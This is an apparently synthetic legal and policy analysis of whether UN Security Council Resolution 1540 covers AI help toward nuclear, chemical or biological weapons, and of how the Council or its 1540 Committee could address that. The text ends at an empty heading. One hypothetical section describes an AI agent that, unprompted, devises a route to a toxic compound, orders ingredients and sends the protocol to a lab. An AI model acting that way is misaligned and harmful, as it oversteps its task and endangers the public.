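# Extending Resolution 1540 to AI or adopting a separate Security Council resolution on AI

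## What Resolution 1540 requires and where AI enters

The United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. The resolution is binding and requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-State actors, meaning people and organisations that act without a state's lawful authority, such as terrorist groups, smugglers, companies and lone individuals. The British diplomat Jennifer MacNaughtan called it the only universal and legally binding instrument that does this in her March 2026 statement to the Council, *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*.

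Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, does not mention artificial intelligence. AI systems can now explain science, plan work and carry out tasks on a computer, and some of these abilities would help someone seeking a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Whether the resolution already covers that kind of help is debatable. If it does not, the Security Council could extend it or adopt a separate resolution on AI.

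### How the Security Council binds states

The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, all UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. A Council decision therefore binds all 193 UN members at once, including the 178 that had no vote on it, while a treaty binds only the states that join it.

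The Security Council's power to impose duties of this kind comes from Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter. To use it, the Council must first determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then make recommendations or decide on measures. These may be military or non-military, according to the United Nations' guide to the Council's practice, *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*.

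Most uses of Chapter VII concern a particular conflict, country or armed group, but Resolution 1540 is more general. According to a September 2004 briefing by Chatham House, the London policy institute, the Council followed its own 1992 declaration in stating that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was a threat to international peace and security, and this allowed it to set binding rules for all states. A new resolution that imposes duties about AI would also have to rest on such a finding, either the one from 2004 or a new one.

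A draft resolution that imposes duties on states passes with nine votes in favour, provided that no permanent member votes against it. Seven members can therefore block a draft by withholding their support. Procedural questions need only the nine votes. In practice, a permanent member's abstention does not block a draft, even though the Charter requires the "concurring votes of the permanent members". *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, an article on Council procedure, gives the extreme case of Resolution 2504 of 2020, which passed with one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining. That had happened only three times before, most recently in 1973. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution on AI can therefore abstain and let it pass without endorsing it.

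Not every paragraph of a Chapter VII resolution is binding. States must do what the Council "decides" they shall do, but "calls upon" and "invites" introduce requests. International lawyers would qualify this distinction, but the choice of verb matters enough that delegations bargain over it.

### The duties of 2004

The main duties in UN Security Council *Resolution 1540 (2004)* are in its first three operative paragraphs (the numbered ones after the preamble), which all use the verb "decides".

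Paragraph 1 bars states from supporting, in any way, a non-State actor that is trying to make, obtain, hold, move or use the weapons or their means of delivery. It does not list specific kinds of support, so money, training and equipment would all fall under it.

Paragraph 2 requires each state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit any non-State actor from manufacturing, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery, in particular for terrorist purposes. The laws must also prohibit attempting, assisting or financing these activities, or taking part as an accomplice. In practice this mostly means criminal law, although the Council left the form to each state's own procedures.

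Paragraph 3 is the longest and requires the most work from states. They must set up domestic controls to prevent the proliferation of both finished weapons and "related materials", which the resolution defines to include certain equipment and technology as well as substances. States have to account for these items, secure them and protect them physically. They also have to police their borders against trafficking and illicit brokering, and control exports and trans-shipment, including the financing and transport that go with a sale. For example, a chemical plant that holds a stock of a listed substance should have to keep count of it, lock it up and obtain a licence before shipping any abroad. Customs officers should be able to stop a shipment that lacks a licence, and a court should be able to punish the exporter.

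The rest of the resolution is less demanding. The Council called on states to draw up control lists where they need them, work with industry, and cooperate against trafficking, and it invited states with the means to help those without. Under paragraph 5, nobody may interpret the resolution in a way that conflicts with the rights and obligations of parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. In paragraph 11, the Council said it intended to monitor implementation and take further decisions if necessary, so its members foresaw in 2004 that they might have to return to the subject.

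The resolution requires these laws and controls to be "appropriate" and "effective", but the Council defined neither term. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, observed in its case study *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* that countries differ over what they consider appropriate. A duty to keep "appropriate" controls can grow as the danger changes, but a government that prefers to do little about AI can also call that appropriate. The resolution requires no sanctions against a state that falls short.

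### Why the Council acted in 2004

Three concerns came together in the winter of 2003–04. One was terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. The United Nations' *Concerns over Draft’s Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement with Intent* records that, in the Council's open debate on the draft resolution, the American representative pointed to Al Qaeda and similar groups, which were willing to commit mass murder and openly wanted weapons of mass destruction.

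Another was private trade. In February 2004 the Pakistani physicist A.Q. Khan confessed on television to running a sales network that had supported other states' nuclear programmes. The Stimson Center describes him as part of a wider pattern in which manufacturers, shippers and brokers supplied both goods and knowledge to countries that wanted the weapons. Khan's customers were governments, so his case helps explain why the resolution covers commercial suppliers as well as terrorists. It also shows that the spread of expertise through private networks was a concern two decades before people could seek it from AI chatbots.

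The law also had gaps. The weapons treaties had different members and provisions, and the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 to intercept suspect shipments, was voluntary and open by invitation only. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a background page from a disarmament campaign, describes the resolution as an attempt to close these gaps as they applied to non-State actors. Delegates supported the draft's aim but had doubts about the text, largely because some thought the Council was acting as a world legislature. That complaint persists and is relevant to any attempt to reopen the text.

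### The Committee, its experts and the record so far

The 1540 Committee is a subsidiary organ of the Council, a body the Charter allows it to set up to carry out a defined part of its work. All fifteen Council members sit on the Committee, so its composition changes as the elected members rotate. The Council created it in 2004 for no more than two years and has renewed its mandate ever since. According to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which supports the Committee, the current mandate runs to 30 November 2032.

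The Committee collects reports from states, records their laws and measures in a standard table known as the matrix, passes requests for assistance to those who might help, runs training and outreach, and reports back to the Council. It also periodically conducts comprehensive reviews of implementation, and the next is due by the end of November 2027. A Group of Experts, which the Council formalized in 2011, does much of the detailed work. The Stimson Center notes that the experts have no agreed mandate to approach a state unprompted, and they may not tell a government how best to carry out the resolution.

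The 1540 Committee's members approve its experts' proposals under a no-objection procedure, in which a proposal passes only if nobody objects, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by the independent organisation Security Council Report. Even an elected member, which has no veto in the Council, can therefore block a proposal alone. A British official recalled in UNODA's newsletter *1540er Issue #4* (2026) that six successive revisions of the draft work programme failed to win agreement in 2025. The 2026 programme was agreed on a single draft, which she attributed partly to its careful avoidance of anything contentious.

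Nearly all states have reported at least once on how they carry out these duties. By August 2025, 185 had submitted a first report and 8 had not, according to *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*, the United Nations' account of that month's Council meeting. The figure was still 185 in March 2026, when Security Council Report also counted 157 states that had named a point of contact, an official who deals with the Committee. In June, UNODA listed Haiti among new contacts, which would bring the count to 158 if the March figure did not already include Haiti.

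These totals are less informative than they seem. First reports were originally due in October 2004. The United Nations' *Guidelines for Reporting* prescribe no template, so a report can be thorough or thin. Contacts can also be inactive. A survey cited by the Stimson Center reached 105 of the 123 states that had contacts in 2020 and drew 34 replies, many from officials unsure of their role.

The matrix is a better indicator. In a commentary for the resolution's twentieth anniversary, the Stimson Center reported that states had filled 56% of its fields by the 2022 review, about six points more than in 2016. A filled field shows only that a state has some measure in place, not that the measure works. Poor countries in particular struggle with the volume of overlapping requirements. At the August 2025 meeting, the Committee's Chair cited 33 requests for assistance from 24 states. Any duty on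 AI would fall on governments, many of which have not yet fully met the requirements set in 2004.

### What counts as AI assistance

AI assistance means help from an AI system to someone trying to design, make, acquire or use a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. It takes several forms, which are useful to different people.

The most familiar use is a chatbot that answers questions. It offers more than a search engine because it can combine scattered material and explain it at the level of the person asking. A related use is troubleshooting. Much laboratory skill is practical knowledge that people learn from colleagues rather than textbooks, and a beginner whose experiment has failed may not know what to look for. An AI model that can discuss the failure, perhaps from a photograph, makes up for some of that missing experience.

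Developers build biological design tools for medicine and basic science, training them on data such as protein sequences and structures. Researchers use the tools to predict how a molecule will behave or to propose new ones. Someone trying to misuse them would normally need scientific training to ask for the right thing and to use the result, so the tools are more useful to people who already have that training.

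Finally, agents are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. They can search for material, write and run software, operate other programs such as design tools, and correct their own mistakes. They therefore do some of the work that a chatbot leaves to its user.

Who can prevent misuse depends on where a model runs. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model has published its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it outside the developer's control. Both cases differ considerably from smuggling a controlled chemical, because there may be no shipment, customs post or seller who knows what the buyer wants. Much of paragraph 3 deals with these things.

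AI has been coming up in meetings on the resolution for some time. In August 2025 Algeria's delegate told the Council that rapid technological advances, including AI, had intensified the threat from non-State actors, the United Nations reported. UNODA's newsletter reports that officials and companies discussed AI alongside semiconductors and biotechnology at an export-control forum in Manila in March 2026, and that scholars discussed AI's effect on the resolution's implementation at a University of Warwick symposium in June. The newsletter also describes a proposed AI tool that would help national authorities identify controlled goods and spot proliferation risks. These discussions have not created any obligations, but they mean that a delegation raising AI in this setting would not be introducing a new subject.

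### How much AI helps so far

The most direct test, a randomised trial published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, showed no clear benefit from AI. In the trial, 153 novices attempted biology laboratory work, one group with AI models from mid-2025 and the other with the internet but no such models. On the main outcome, 5.2% of the AI group completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

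Those percentages amount to roughly four people against five, which is very little evidence. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% range for the effect of AI from about nine percentage points worse to six points better, and six points better would nearly double the success rate. The trial therefore counts against the boldest claim, that a 2025 chatbot could get most beginners through a long piece of laboratory work, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. It also tested only novices, so it doesn't show whether the same models would help a trained biologist. No comparable trial of the considerably more capable 2026 models seems to have appeared by early October of that year.

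AI developers have been more worried than this result alone would justify. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training who sought such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In 2026 developers again judged that their models warranted precautions for chemical and biological risk.

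These judgements deserve some weight from diplomats. Developers can test a model with its safeguards removed, which outsiders can seldom do, and the restrictions cost them money and annoy legitimate users, which gives them a reason not to overstate the risk. But they are assessing their own products, and "we cannot rule it out" is a reason for caution rather than a measurement. The judgements also concern chemistry and biology. The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material, which no AI model can supply.

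AI assistance seems to be a plausible and probably growing risk, though nobody has measured its size well. That may be enough for the Council to act. In the preamble to Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, the Council said it was gravely concerned by the "risk" that non-State actors "may acquire" these weapons, without first establishing how likely they were to succeed. The weak evidence matters more for how the Council responds than for whether it does. It is hard to justify costly and rigid duties for 193 states when the next trial could change estimates of the risk, and easier to justify measures that governments can tighten or relax.

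### The four routes

Reinterpretation is the lightest option. States would read the existing text of Resolution 1540 as covering AI assistance and apply that reading in their own laws and controls. The Security Council would not have to vote, but states would also be free to reject the reading.

The 1540 Committee could address AI through its existing guidance, training, matrix or comprehensive review, as far as its mandate allows and if none of its fifteen members objects. But it cannot create new legal duties.

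A follow-up resolution would leave the 2004 text in place and could add duties on AI or give the 1540 Committee new tasks. The Council has adopted follow-ups to Resolution 1540 five times, in 2006, 2008, 2011, 2016 and 2022. A standalone resolution would instead treat AI as a subject of its own, with its own legal basis and possibly its own committee, and could cover dangers unrelated to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Either kind of resolution needs nine votes and no veto.

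## Testing whether the 2004 text already covers AI assistance

Reinterpretation can go only as far as the 2004 text allows. That text already covers much deliberate help. A government that gives an AI model to a group seeking a chemical weapon breaches the resolution, and every state must outlaw knowing assistance by anyone else. The text does much less about companies that unknowingly help someone through their products, and very little about models that anyone can download.

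### Rules for interpreting a Council resolution

Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out detailed rules for interpreting treaties, starting from the ordinary meaning of the words in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Security Council resolutions have no equivalent rules, so lawyers rely on a few opinions of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, and on the writing of practitioners.

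In its advisory opinion on Namibia, the ICJ (1971) considered the argument that certain Security Council resolutions only exhorted states and did not bind them. The court said in paragraph 114 that a resolution's language must be analysed carefully before deciding whether it is binding. The relevant evidence is the resolution's terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked, and any other circumstances that help establish its legal consequences.

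Resolution 1540 passes this test easily for its main duties. The Council cited Chapter VII and used the verb "decides". The UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), the record of the vote, shows that Pakistan's ambassador said binding obligations arose only from paragraphs 1 to 5, which the sponsors had grouped together at Pakistan's request. No other speaker that day contradicted him.

Determining what a binding paragraph covers is harder. Paragraph 94 of the ICJ's *Unilateral Declaration of Independence (Advisory Opinion)* (2010), which concerned Kosovo, is the fullest guide. The Court accepted that the rules for interpreting treaties may help, but noted that a single body issues a resolution after a vote, and that the resolution can bind states that had no part in writing it. An interpreter may therefore also need to consider what Council members said at the time, other resolutions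 on the same subject, and the later practice of UN organs and affected states. The Court then rejected the claim that the Council's resolution on Kosovo contained an unwritten ban on declaring independence. An argument that Resolution 1540 contains an unwritten duty to license AI models would likely face the same difficulty.

Michael Wood, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, reached broadly similar conclusions in *The Interpretation of Security Council Resolutions* (1998) and in a 2017 article revisiting the subject after the Kosovo opinion. He argued that interpreters should look for the Council's intention as expressed in its words, in light of the surrounding circumstances. He also warned that diplomats often draft resolutions in a hurry and under political pressure, so lawyers should be more hesitant to base an argument on one word than they would be with a treaty. The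 last clause of paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540, for example, is not quite grammatical in how it combines attempts, accomplices, assistance and finance, but it clearly includes assistance.

The 2004 text may cover AI assistance even though its drafters were not thinking about chatbots. In a 2009 dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua over an 1858 treaty, the ICJ held that when parties use a generic term in a treaty of unlimited duration, one should presume that they meant its scope to change over time. Resolution 1540 is not a treaty, but it has no end date, and "support" and "technology" are generic terms. It is better to ask whether AI assistance is an instance of what the Council described than whether the drafters foresaw it.

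### Who has the last word

The Security Council has the authority to interpret Resolution 1540. The ICJ's predecessor observed in 1923 that only the body with power to change a rule can interpret it authoritatively, and Wood applied this principle to resolutions. In the Kosovo case, the ICJ likewise said that a political organ is responsible in the first place for interpreting its own decisions. The Council could settle the question with a clarifying paragraph in a new resolution, but that would not be reinterpretation in the sense used here.

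No one else can give a binding interpretation. The ICJ could give an advisory opinion if the Council or the General Assembly asked for one. It would carry great weight but wouldn't bind states, and it would probably take a year or more. The 1540 Committee can record what governments do and discuss it with them, but its interpretation doesn't bind them either. In practice, each government's lawyers interpret the resolution for themselves, and a disagreement between two governments can last indefinitely.

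State practice could narrow the disagreement. The ICJ referred to the practice of states "affected" by a resolution. Resolution 1540 affects every state, so practice would have to be widespread and fairly consistent before it showed much about the resolution's meaning. If thirty governments amended their weapons laws to mention AI models and told the Committee that they did so to carry out paragraph 2, that would be good evidence that the reading is reasonable, but it wouldn't oblige other governments to follow. Conference speeches about AI count for less than a statute, a prosecution or a refused export licence that a government attributes to the resolution.

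Silence from the others would be hard to interpret, because governments with doubts about the resolution may ignore a broad reading without accepting it. When the Council adopted the text, Pakistan's ambassador said that the Council "cannot legislate for the world" and described this as the general view in the open debate. In 2007 Cuba complained of the resolution's "deliberately ambiguous provisions", according to Reaching Critical Will.

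### What the operative paragraphs cover

The ban on state help in paragraph 1 covers "any form of support", with no exception for information or services. In the Namibia opinion, the ICJ similarly told states not to lend South Africa "any support or any form of assistance" in occupying the territory. The dealings that states had to avoid included certain treaties, diplomatic missions and economic relationships. Part of that list followed from a separate duty not to recognise South African rule, so the comparison is loose. It does at least show that the Court didn't confine assistance to money and arms.

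The paragraph covers support to an actor that is attempting to get a weapon, even if the support doesn't contribute to the attempt. A government that gives such a group an AI model for writing propaganda would also breach it.

Paragraph 2 requires national laws against non-state actors who seek the weapons, and these laws must also cover those who "assist or finance" them. The text doesn't define assistance, so there is no reason to treat help through a computer differently from help in a laboratory. It also doesn't mention knowledge or intent, so each country's criminal law determines what is required. Most countries require that an accomplice at least knew what the other person was doing. The phrase "in particular for terrorist purposes" emphasizes terrorism without limiting the paragraph to it. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, noted that the resolution doesn't rely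 on any definition of "terrorist", so a lone poisoner without a cause is also covered.

The argument over AI is closest on paragraph 3, which requires states to take effective measures to establish domestic controls against proliferation, "including by establishing appropriate controls over related materials". Lawyers who favour a broad reading will stress the word "including". If controls over related materials are only part of what the Council required, a state where large AI developers operate may need other measures, such as a rule that hosted models must refuse certain requests.

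The narrower reading relies on the four sub-paragraphs that follow, which describe the controls that states must have over "such items". Accounting, physical protection and border checks all assume an object that somebody holds or moves. Sub-paragraph (d) mentions services, but only those related to exports and trans-shipment, such as finance and transport, which excludes an ordinary chatbot subscription. The opening words probably permit a government to cite Resolution 1540 as its reason for regulating AI models, but it is much harder to show that they oblige a government to regulate them.

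The adjectives don't settle the question either. Words like "appropriate" leave states some freedom, and several Council members explained in 2004 how they understood it. The American representative said that each state would have to review its laws and determine what was necessary. Spain's representative said that states could translate the obligations into domestic law as they wished, and Germany's said that the Council set the goals while states would establish the concrete rules. "Effective" limits that freedom somewhat, because a control that plainly fails to stop anyone can't meet that standard.

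One American remark does help the broader reading. The representative said that all states should maintain adequate controls over their nuclear material, equipment "and expertise". If the sponsor involved longest in the draft had expertise in mind, the resolution was never only about physical goods.

Paragraph 8(d) calls on states to find ways to "work with and inform industry and the public" about their obligations under national non-proliferation laws. This is a request about existing obligations, so a government can use it to tell an AI company that knowingly helping a customer make a nerve agent is a crime, but not to create a duty to test models. In 2012, UNODA brought together industry associations and companies from the nuclear, chemical, biological, finance, transport and aerospace sectors for a first conference on the resolution. Including AI developers in such meetings would not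 require changing the text.

### Three definitions

The UN Security Council attached three definitions to the resolution in a footnote, and they decide most of the difficult cases.

"Means of delivery" are missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems that can deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and are "specially designed for such use". An AI-guided drone built to spray a pathogen would count, as would its guidance system if treated as part of the drone. A chatbot would not count, nor would a farm drone with ordinary navigation software, even if someone planned to misuse it.

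A "non-State actor" is an "individual or entity" that is not acting under the lawful authority of any state when it carries out activities the resolution covers. Companies, universities and private developers all qualify. The word "lawful" matters when a government uses a militia or a front company, because a government that has joined a treaty banning chemical weapons, for example, could hardly claim that it had lawfully authorised a militia to make them.

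The most important definition for AI is "related materials". It includes materials, equipment and technology that "could be used" to design, develop, produce or use the weapons or their means of delivery, but only if they are "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements, or included on national control lists". An AI model that gives excellent advice on making a toxin is therefore not a related material until a treaty, arrangement or national control list covers it.

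The definition doesn't make clear whose list matters. Read literally, it would let a single government add an AI model to its own list and oblige every other state to control it. That would give one state a power over the rest that the Council barely claimed in 2004, and nothing in the adoption record suggests that members intended it. The safer reading is that each state must control the items on its own list and those covered by the treaties and arrangements relevant to it.

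Whether a general-purpose model counts as "technology" is less of an obstacle than it first appears, because the resolution doesn't adopt the usual export-control definition. That definition covers specific information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A large language model fits it poorly because the model holds an enormous range of information, only a tiny part of it about weapons, as numbers that nobody can read directly. A government that wants to list model weights, the trained parameters that determine a model's behaviour, can still name them.

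### Whether dual-use technology falls outside

Punzi argues in *New technologies and AI* (2024) that the resolution has a more basic gap. She writes that dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful applications, "seem to be excluded" because all the provisions refer to applications specifically intended for proliferation. Almost every AI system that might help with a weapon is dual-use, so if she is right, reinterpreting the resolution would be close to useless.

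The definition of related materials contradicts her. It covers what "could be used" for weapons, whatever the owner intends, and the control lists it refers to consist largely of dual-use goods. A fermenter can make vaccine or anthrax, and many nerve-agent precursors have ordinary industrial uses. The drafters also knew how to restrict a definition to purpose-built items, since they used "specially designed" for means of delivery in the same footnote. Wood's warning about reading too much into differences of wording applies, but this difference fits the purpose of the controls, which would be pointless if they reached only goods made for weapons.

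China's statement after the vote is further evidence that the resolution affects dual-use goods. Its representative told the Council that countries must keep the right to use and share dual-use science and technology for peaceful purposes, and he would have had little reason to raise the matter otherwise. The preamble contains a similar assurance and a warning against using peaceful purposes as a cover.

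Punzi's claim is closer to correct if limited to items that appear on no list, because an unlisted dual-use model falls outside the controls on related materials. She also concludes, correctly, that AI can itself be a "means of delivery" if it is autonomous and designed to deliver such weapons, but few of the systems that now worry governments fit that description. She cites passages in the follow-up resolutions of 2016 and 2022 about the use of rapid advances in science and technology for proliferation. Under the Kosovo approach, those passages help to interpret the 2004 text, and they support reading it with current technology in mind.

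Nicolini raises a related objection in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*. She argues that AI-enabled weapons fall outside Resolution 1540, which doesn't mention AI, algorithms or software. She is right about the weapons she has in mind, such as autonomous drones with conventional explosives, because they are not nuclear, chemical or biological. But she expressly sets aside AI that helps people make those three kinds of weapon. The absence of the word "AI" proves little about whether the resolution covers such help, because the resolution doesn't mention fermenters or centrifuges either.

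### AI on the control lists

The clearest attempt to put AI models on a control list came from the United States. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which added entry 4E091 to the American control list. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries. The department placed the entry in the "technology" part of its list, which supports the view that weights can also be technology under Resolution 1540.

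That control never took practical effect. Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. There is no clear sign of a replacement control on model weights in 2026, but governments revise their control lists often, so an adviser should check the current ones.

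The entry would have had limited value against terrorists anyway. It left out open-weight models, which are the easiest for a terrorist to obtain. Its threshold was also 10²⁶ training operations, far more than specialised biological tools generally need. A government could therefore have applied the rule perfectly and still let the tools most relevant to a trained biologist be exported without a licence.

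Multilateral control lists come closer to covering AI assistance in one narrow area. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement of some forty governments that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological items, agreed in 2021 to control software that is designed for DNA and RNA synthesisers and can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. An AI program could meet that description, but a general protein-design model run on an ordinary computer would not, because it was not designed for a synthesiser.

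Governments can include software in their control lists. Nicolini points to the controls on intrusion software under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, and to the software categories in the European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation. But Wassenaar's members, which include Russia, decide by consensus, so a new entry for AI models is unlikely for now. These lists also generally exempt information in the public domain.

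Being on a national control list does not by itself make an AI technology a related material. In 2020 China added some AI technologies, including personalised recommendation systems, to its catalogue of restricted exports. Recommendation software for a video app could not sensibly be used to design or produce a weapon, so it is not a related material.

The European Union and the United States, among others, have "catch-all" controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows, or the authorities have said, that it may be intended for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. These controls suit AI better than a list does because they depend on the customer and the intended use. Paragraph 3(d) of the resolution requires "end-user controls", but it attaches them to "such items", so it is doubtful whether every state must have a catch-all for unlisted software.

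### A government gives an armed group access to a model

Paragraph 1 covers this case as long as the group is attempting to obtain a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. It applies whether the government hands over the weights, pays for an account or lends the group an engineer to run the system. The model doesn't have to be on a control list, because paragraph 1 doesn't depend on the definition of "related materials".

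The outcome depends mostly on what the group is doing and what the government knows. If the group has no interest in these weapons, Resolution 1540 doesn't apply, although the support may well breach other rules. If the group is pursuing them without the government's knowledge, the text is unclear. A strict reader would say that the paragraph doesn't require knowledge. But it is difficult for a government to "refrain" from supporting an attempt it has no reason to suspect, and a tribunal would probably look for knowledge or good grounds for suspicion. The phrase "providing ... support to non-State actors" is also a rather poor fit for a free chatbot that a ministry offers to the whole population and a member of the group happens to use.

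### A company's hosted chatbot helps a terrorist

The resolution is easy to apply to the user. Someone who asks a chatbot for help making a chemical weapon, and acts on the answers, is attempting to make one, and paragraph 2 requires every state to have a law against that.

Whether the company is liable depends on what it knew. If its monitoring staff noticed the conversations, understood them and left the account open because the customer paid well, most criminal laws would treat that as assistance. A state whose law doesn't cover this has not properly carried out paragraph 2. If nobody at the company knew, it is usually not an accomplice. A state could make careless operation of a chatbot an offence, but the resolution doesn't clearly require it to. The company would have a duty to screen dangerous requests only if its government had chosen to create one.

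Under export law, a licensing authority could treat the chatbot's answer itself as an export of controlled technology if it gives a user abroad specific, non-public information on producing a controlled item. In many cases the company would reply that the model only combined information from published papers. The public-domain exemption would then probably protect the company, even though combining that information was exactly what the user needed.

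The 2004 text covers terrorists and companies that knowingly help them, but it leaves unwitting help, which is likely to be far more common, to national discretion.

### A developer publishes an open-weight model

The case for reinterpretation is weakest when a developer releases a capable model for anyone to download. Perhaps one downloader in several million wants a weapon, and the developer doesn't know who that is. Ordinary accomplice liability usually requires more than awareness that some unknown person may misuse a useful product, so paragraph 2 covers the release only in unusual cases, such as when the developer trained the model on weapons work and published it so that extremists could use it.

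Paragraph 3 doesn't help much more. Published weights were outside even the American list of January 2025, and the multilateral lists exempt public-domain information. Once thousands of people have copied a file, a state can no longer account for it or secure it. A state could still rely on the paragraph's opening words to require tests before publication, and it might be wise to, but another state could decline with an equally respectable argument from the same paragraph. The current text does not cover publication of an open-weight model unless the developer means to help or the state has put such models on its list.

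### A biological design tool goes abroad electronically

Here a company or university sends a design tool to a foreign laboratory as a download. Paragraph 3(d) requires controls on exports of related materials but leaves unclear whether a file transfer is an export. National practice is a fairly good guide, since the European Union's regulation and American law both treat sending controlled software and technology across a border electronically as an export. If the paragraph covered only physical shipments, anyone could avoid the controls by emailing a file, which can hardly be what the Council meant by "effective". Committee guidance on export controls can help states that have not yet updated their laws.

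Whether a state must control the transfer of a tool depends mostly on whether a control list covers it. If the tool falls within the Australia Group's software entry and the sending state applies that list, the state must control the transfer. A protein-design tool outside the entry can leave the country freely unless the state has a catch-all control and some reason to suspect the recipient. If the sender knows that the recipient is making a weapon, the transfer is assistance under paragraph 2, whether or not a list covers the tool.

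Remote access complicates this because the foreign laboratory may never receive the tool, and may instead use it through a website hosted on a server in the sending state. Governments differ on whether that counts as an export, and Resolution 1540 does not settle the question. The legal result can therefore depend on whether a scientist downloads a program or uses it in a browser, although the help is the same.

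### An AI agent acts without a human instruction

A company might ask an AI agent to find cheaper ways to make an industrial chemical. Without anyone telling it to, the agent might then work out a route to a toxic compound, order the ingredients and send the protocol to a contract laboratory. Paragraph 2 requires States to adopt laws that bind non-State actors, so one might ask whether the agent is one.

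An AI agent is almost certainly not a "non-State actor" under Resolution 1540, which defines the term as an "individual or entity" not acting under a state's lawful authority. "Individual" ordinarily means a human being. "Entity" is broader, but in Council practice it refers to companies, groups and organisations, and the definition implies something that could act under a state's lawful authority. No state is known to treat AI software as a legal person. Calling an agent an "entity" would oblige 193 governments to prohibit conduct by a program that they cannot fine or imprison, and it would let the people behind the program shift blame to it.

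The question is therefore what those people knew and intended. If an employee saw what the agent was doing and let it continue, the law of assistance can apply to the employee and perhaps to the company. If nobody knew about it or intended anything like it, there may be no offender under paragraph 2. Most domestic criminal laws would have the same problem, so it isn't unique to the resolution.

The physical controls still work, however. A supplier of a controlled precursor must know its customer and have the right licence whether a chemist or a program placed the order, and a contract laboratory has the same duties as before. When an AI agent acts alone, applying the 2004 duties to suppliers may do more good than adding legal rules about the agent's status.

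### What states would gain from reinterpretation

The main advantage of relying on Resolution 1540 is that it has bound every UN member since 2004, including those that have stayed out of the weapons treaties or the export-control arrangements. A justice ministry that finds its weapons statute limited to supplying "materials" can amend it now to cover knowing help through software, and can tell its parliament that the change carries out an existing obligation. A delegation can make the same point to other governments without asking the Council for anything. Few lawyers would object to reading the resolution as covering deliberate assistance.

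Governments would have difficulty knowing how much to require of AI developers. One state might oblige companies to test their models for weapons risks, screen users and report suspicious requests, while another might only send companies information about its criminal law. Both could call their measures "appropriate". They would have no common standard for judging each other's measures, and only the Council could settle a disagreement. When a state regulates factories that hold dangerous chemicals too loosely, distance and customs checks partly limit the harm to its neighbours, but a person who wants help from an AI model can use whichever one its home government regulates least.

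## What the 1540 Committee can do without a new resolution

The 1540 Committee can record what governments already do about AI, advise them, and find help for those that want to do more, but it can't settle how much they must require of AI developers. Its main tools are the matrix, voluntary technical guides, an annual programme of work, outreach, and a service that matches requests for help with offers. All of them could cover AI under the current mandate, as long as the Committee keeps to the parts of the 2004 text that already apply to AI assistance. Getting its members to agree is harder, because any one of the fifteen can block a proposal.

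### What the matrix records now

The matrix is a long form in eight parts that broadly follow the resolution. Bhutan's completed matrix (1540 Committee, 2020) is one example. The part on paragraph 2 has a row for each activity that states must prohibit, such as manufacturing or acquiring a weapon, and further rows for attempting, assisting in or financing these activities. Each row has two boxes for each type of weapon (nuclear, chemical and biological), one for the law and one for its enforcement.

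An "X" in a box means the Committee considers that the state has taken the required steps, or has pointed to a law or official practice as evidence of them. A question mark means the references are incomplete or may not be relevant, and a blank means the Committee has too little information. The Committee warns in the preface that nobody should use the matrix to measure compliance.

Several rows of the matrix are already relevant to AI, including the row on assistance. In the part on export controls, the relevant rows cover control lists of "materials, equipment and technology", end-user controls, catch-all clauses and "intangible technology transfers", meaning transfers by download, email or conversation rather than by shipment. UNICRI's *UNSCR1540 Operative Paragraph 3* (2024), an explanatory text from the UN's crime and justice research institute, pairs the wording of paragraph 3 with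 the matching parts of the matrix, which makes it a useful starting point for an official working out where a new law belongs.

Bhutan's matrix shows how little the form can reveal about AI. The row on assistance had an "X" for all three kinds of weapon, based on an article of the constitution, an international convention on terrorist bombings, the laws ratifying two weapons treaties, and one article of the penal code. That list does not show whether a Bhutanese court would treat help through software as assistance. The rows on control lists, intangible transfers, end-user controls and catch-all clauses were all blank. Bhutan had last reported in 2013, seven years before the Committee approved the matrix, so a blank could mean that the country had no such law or that nobody had told the Committee about one.

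### Adding AI to the matrix

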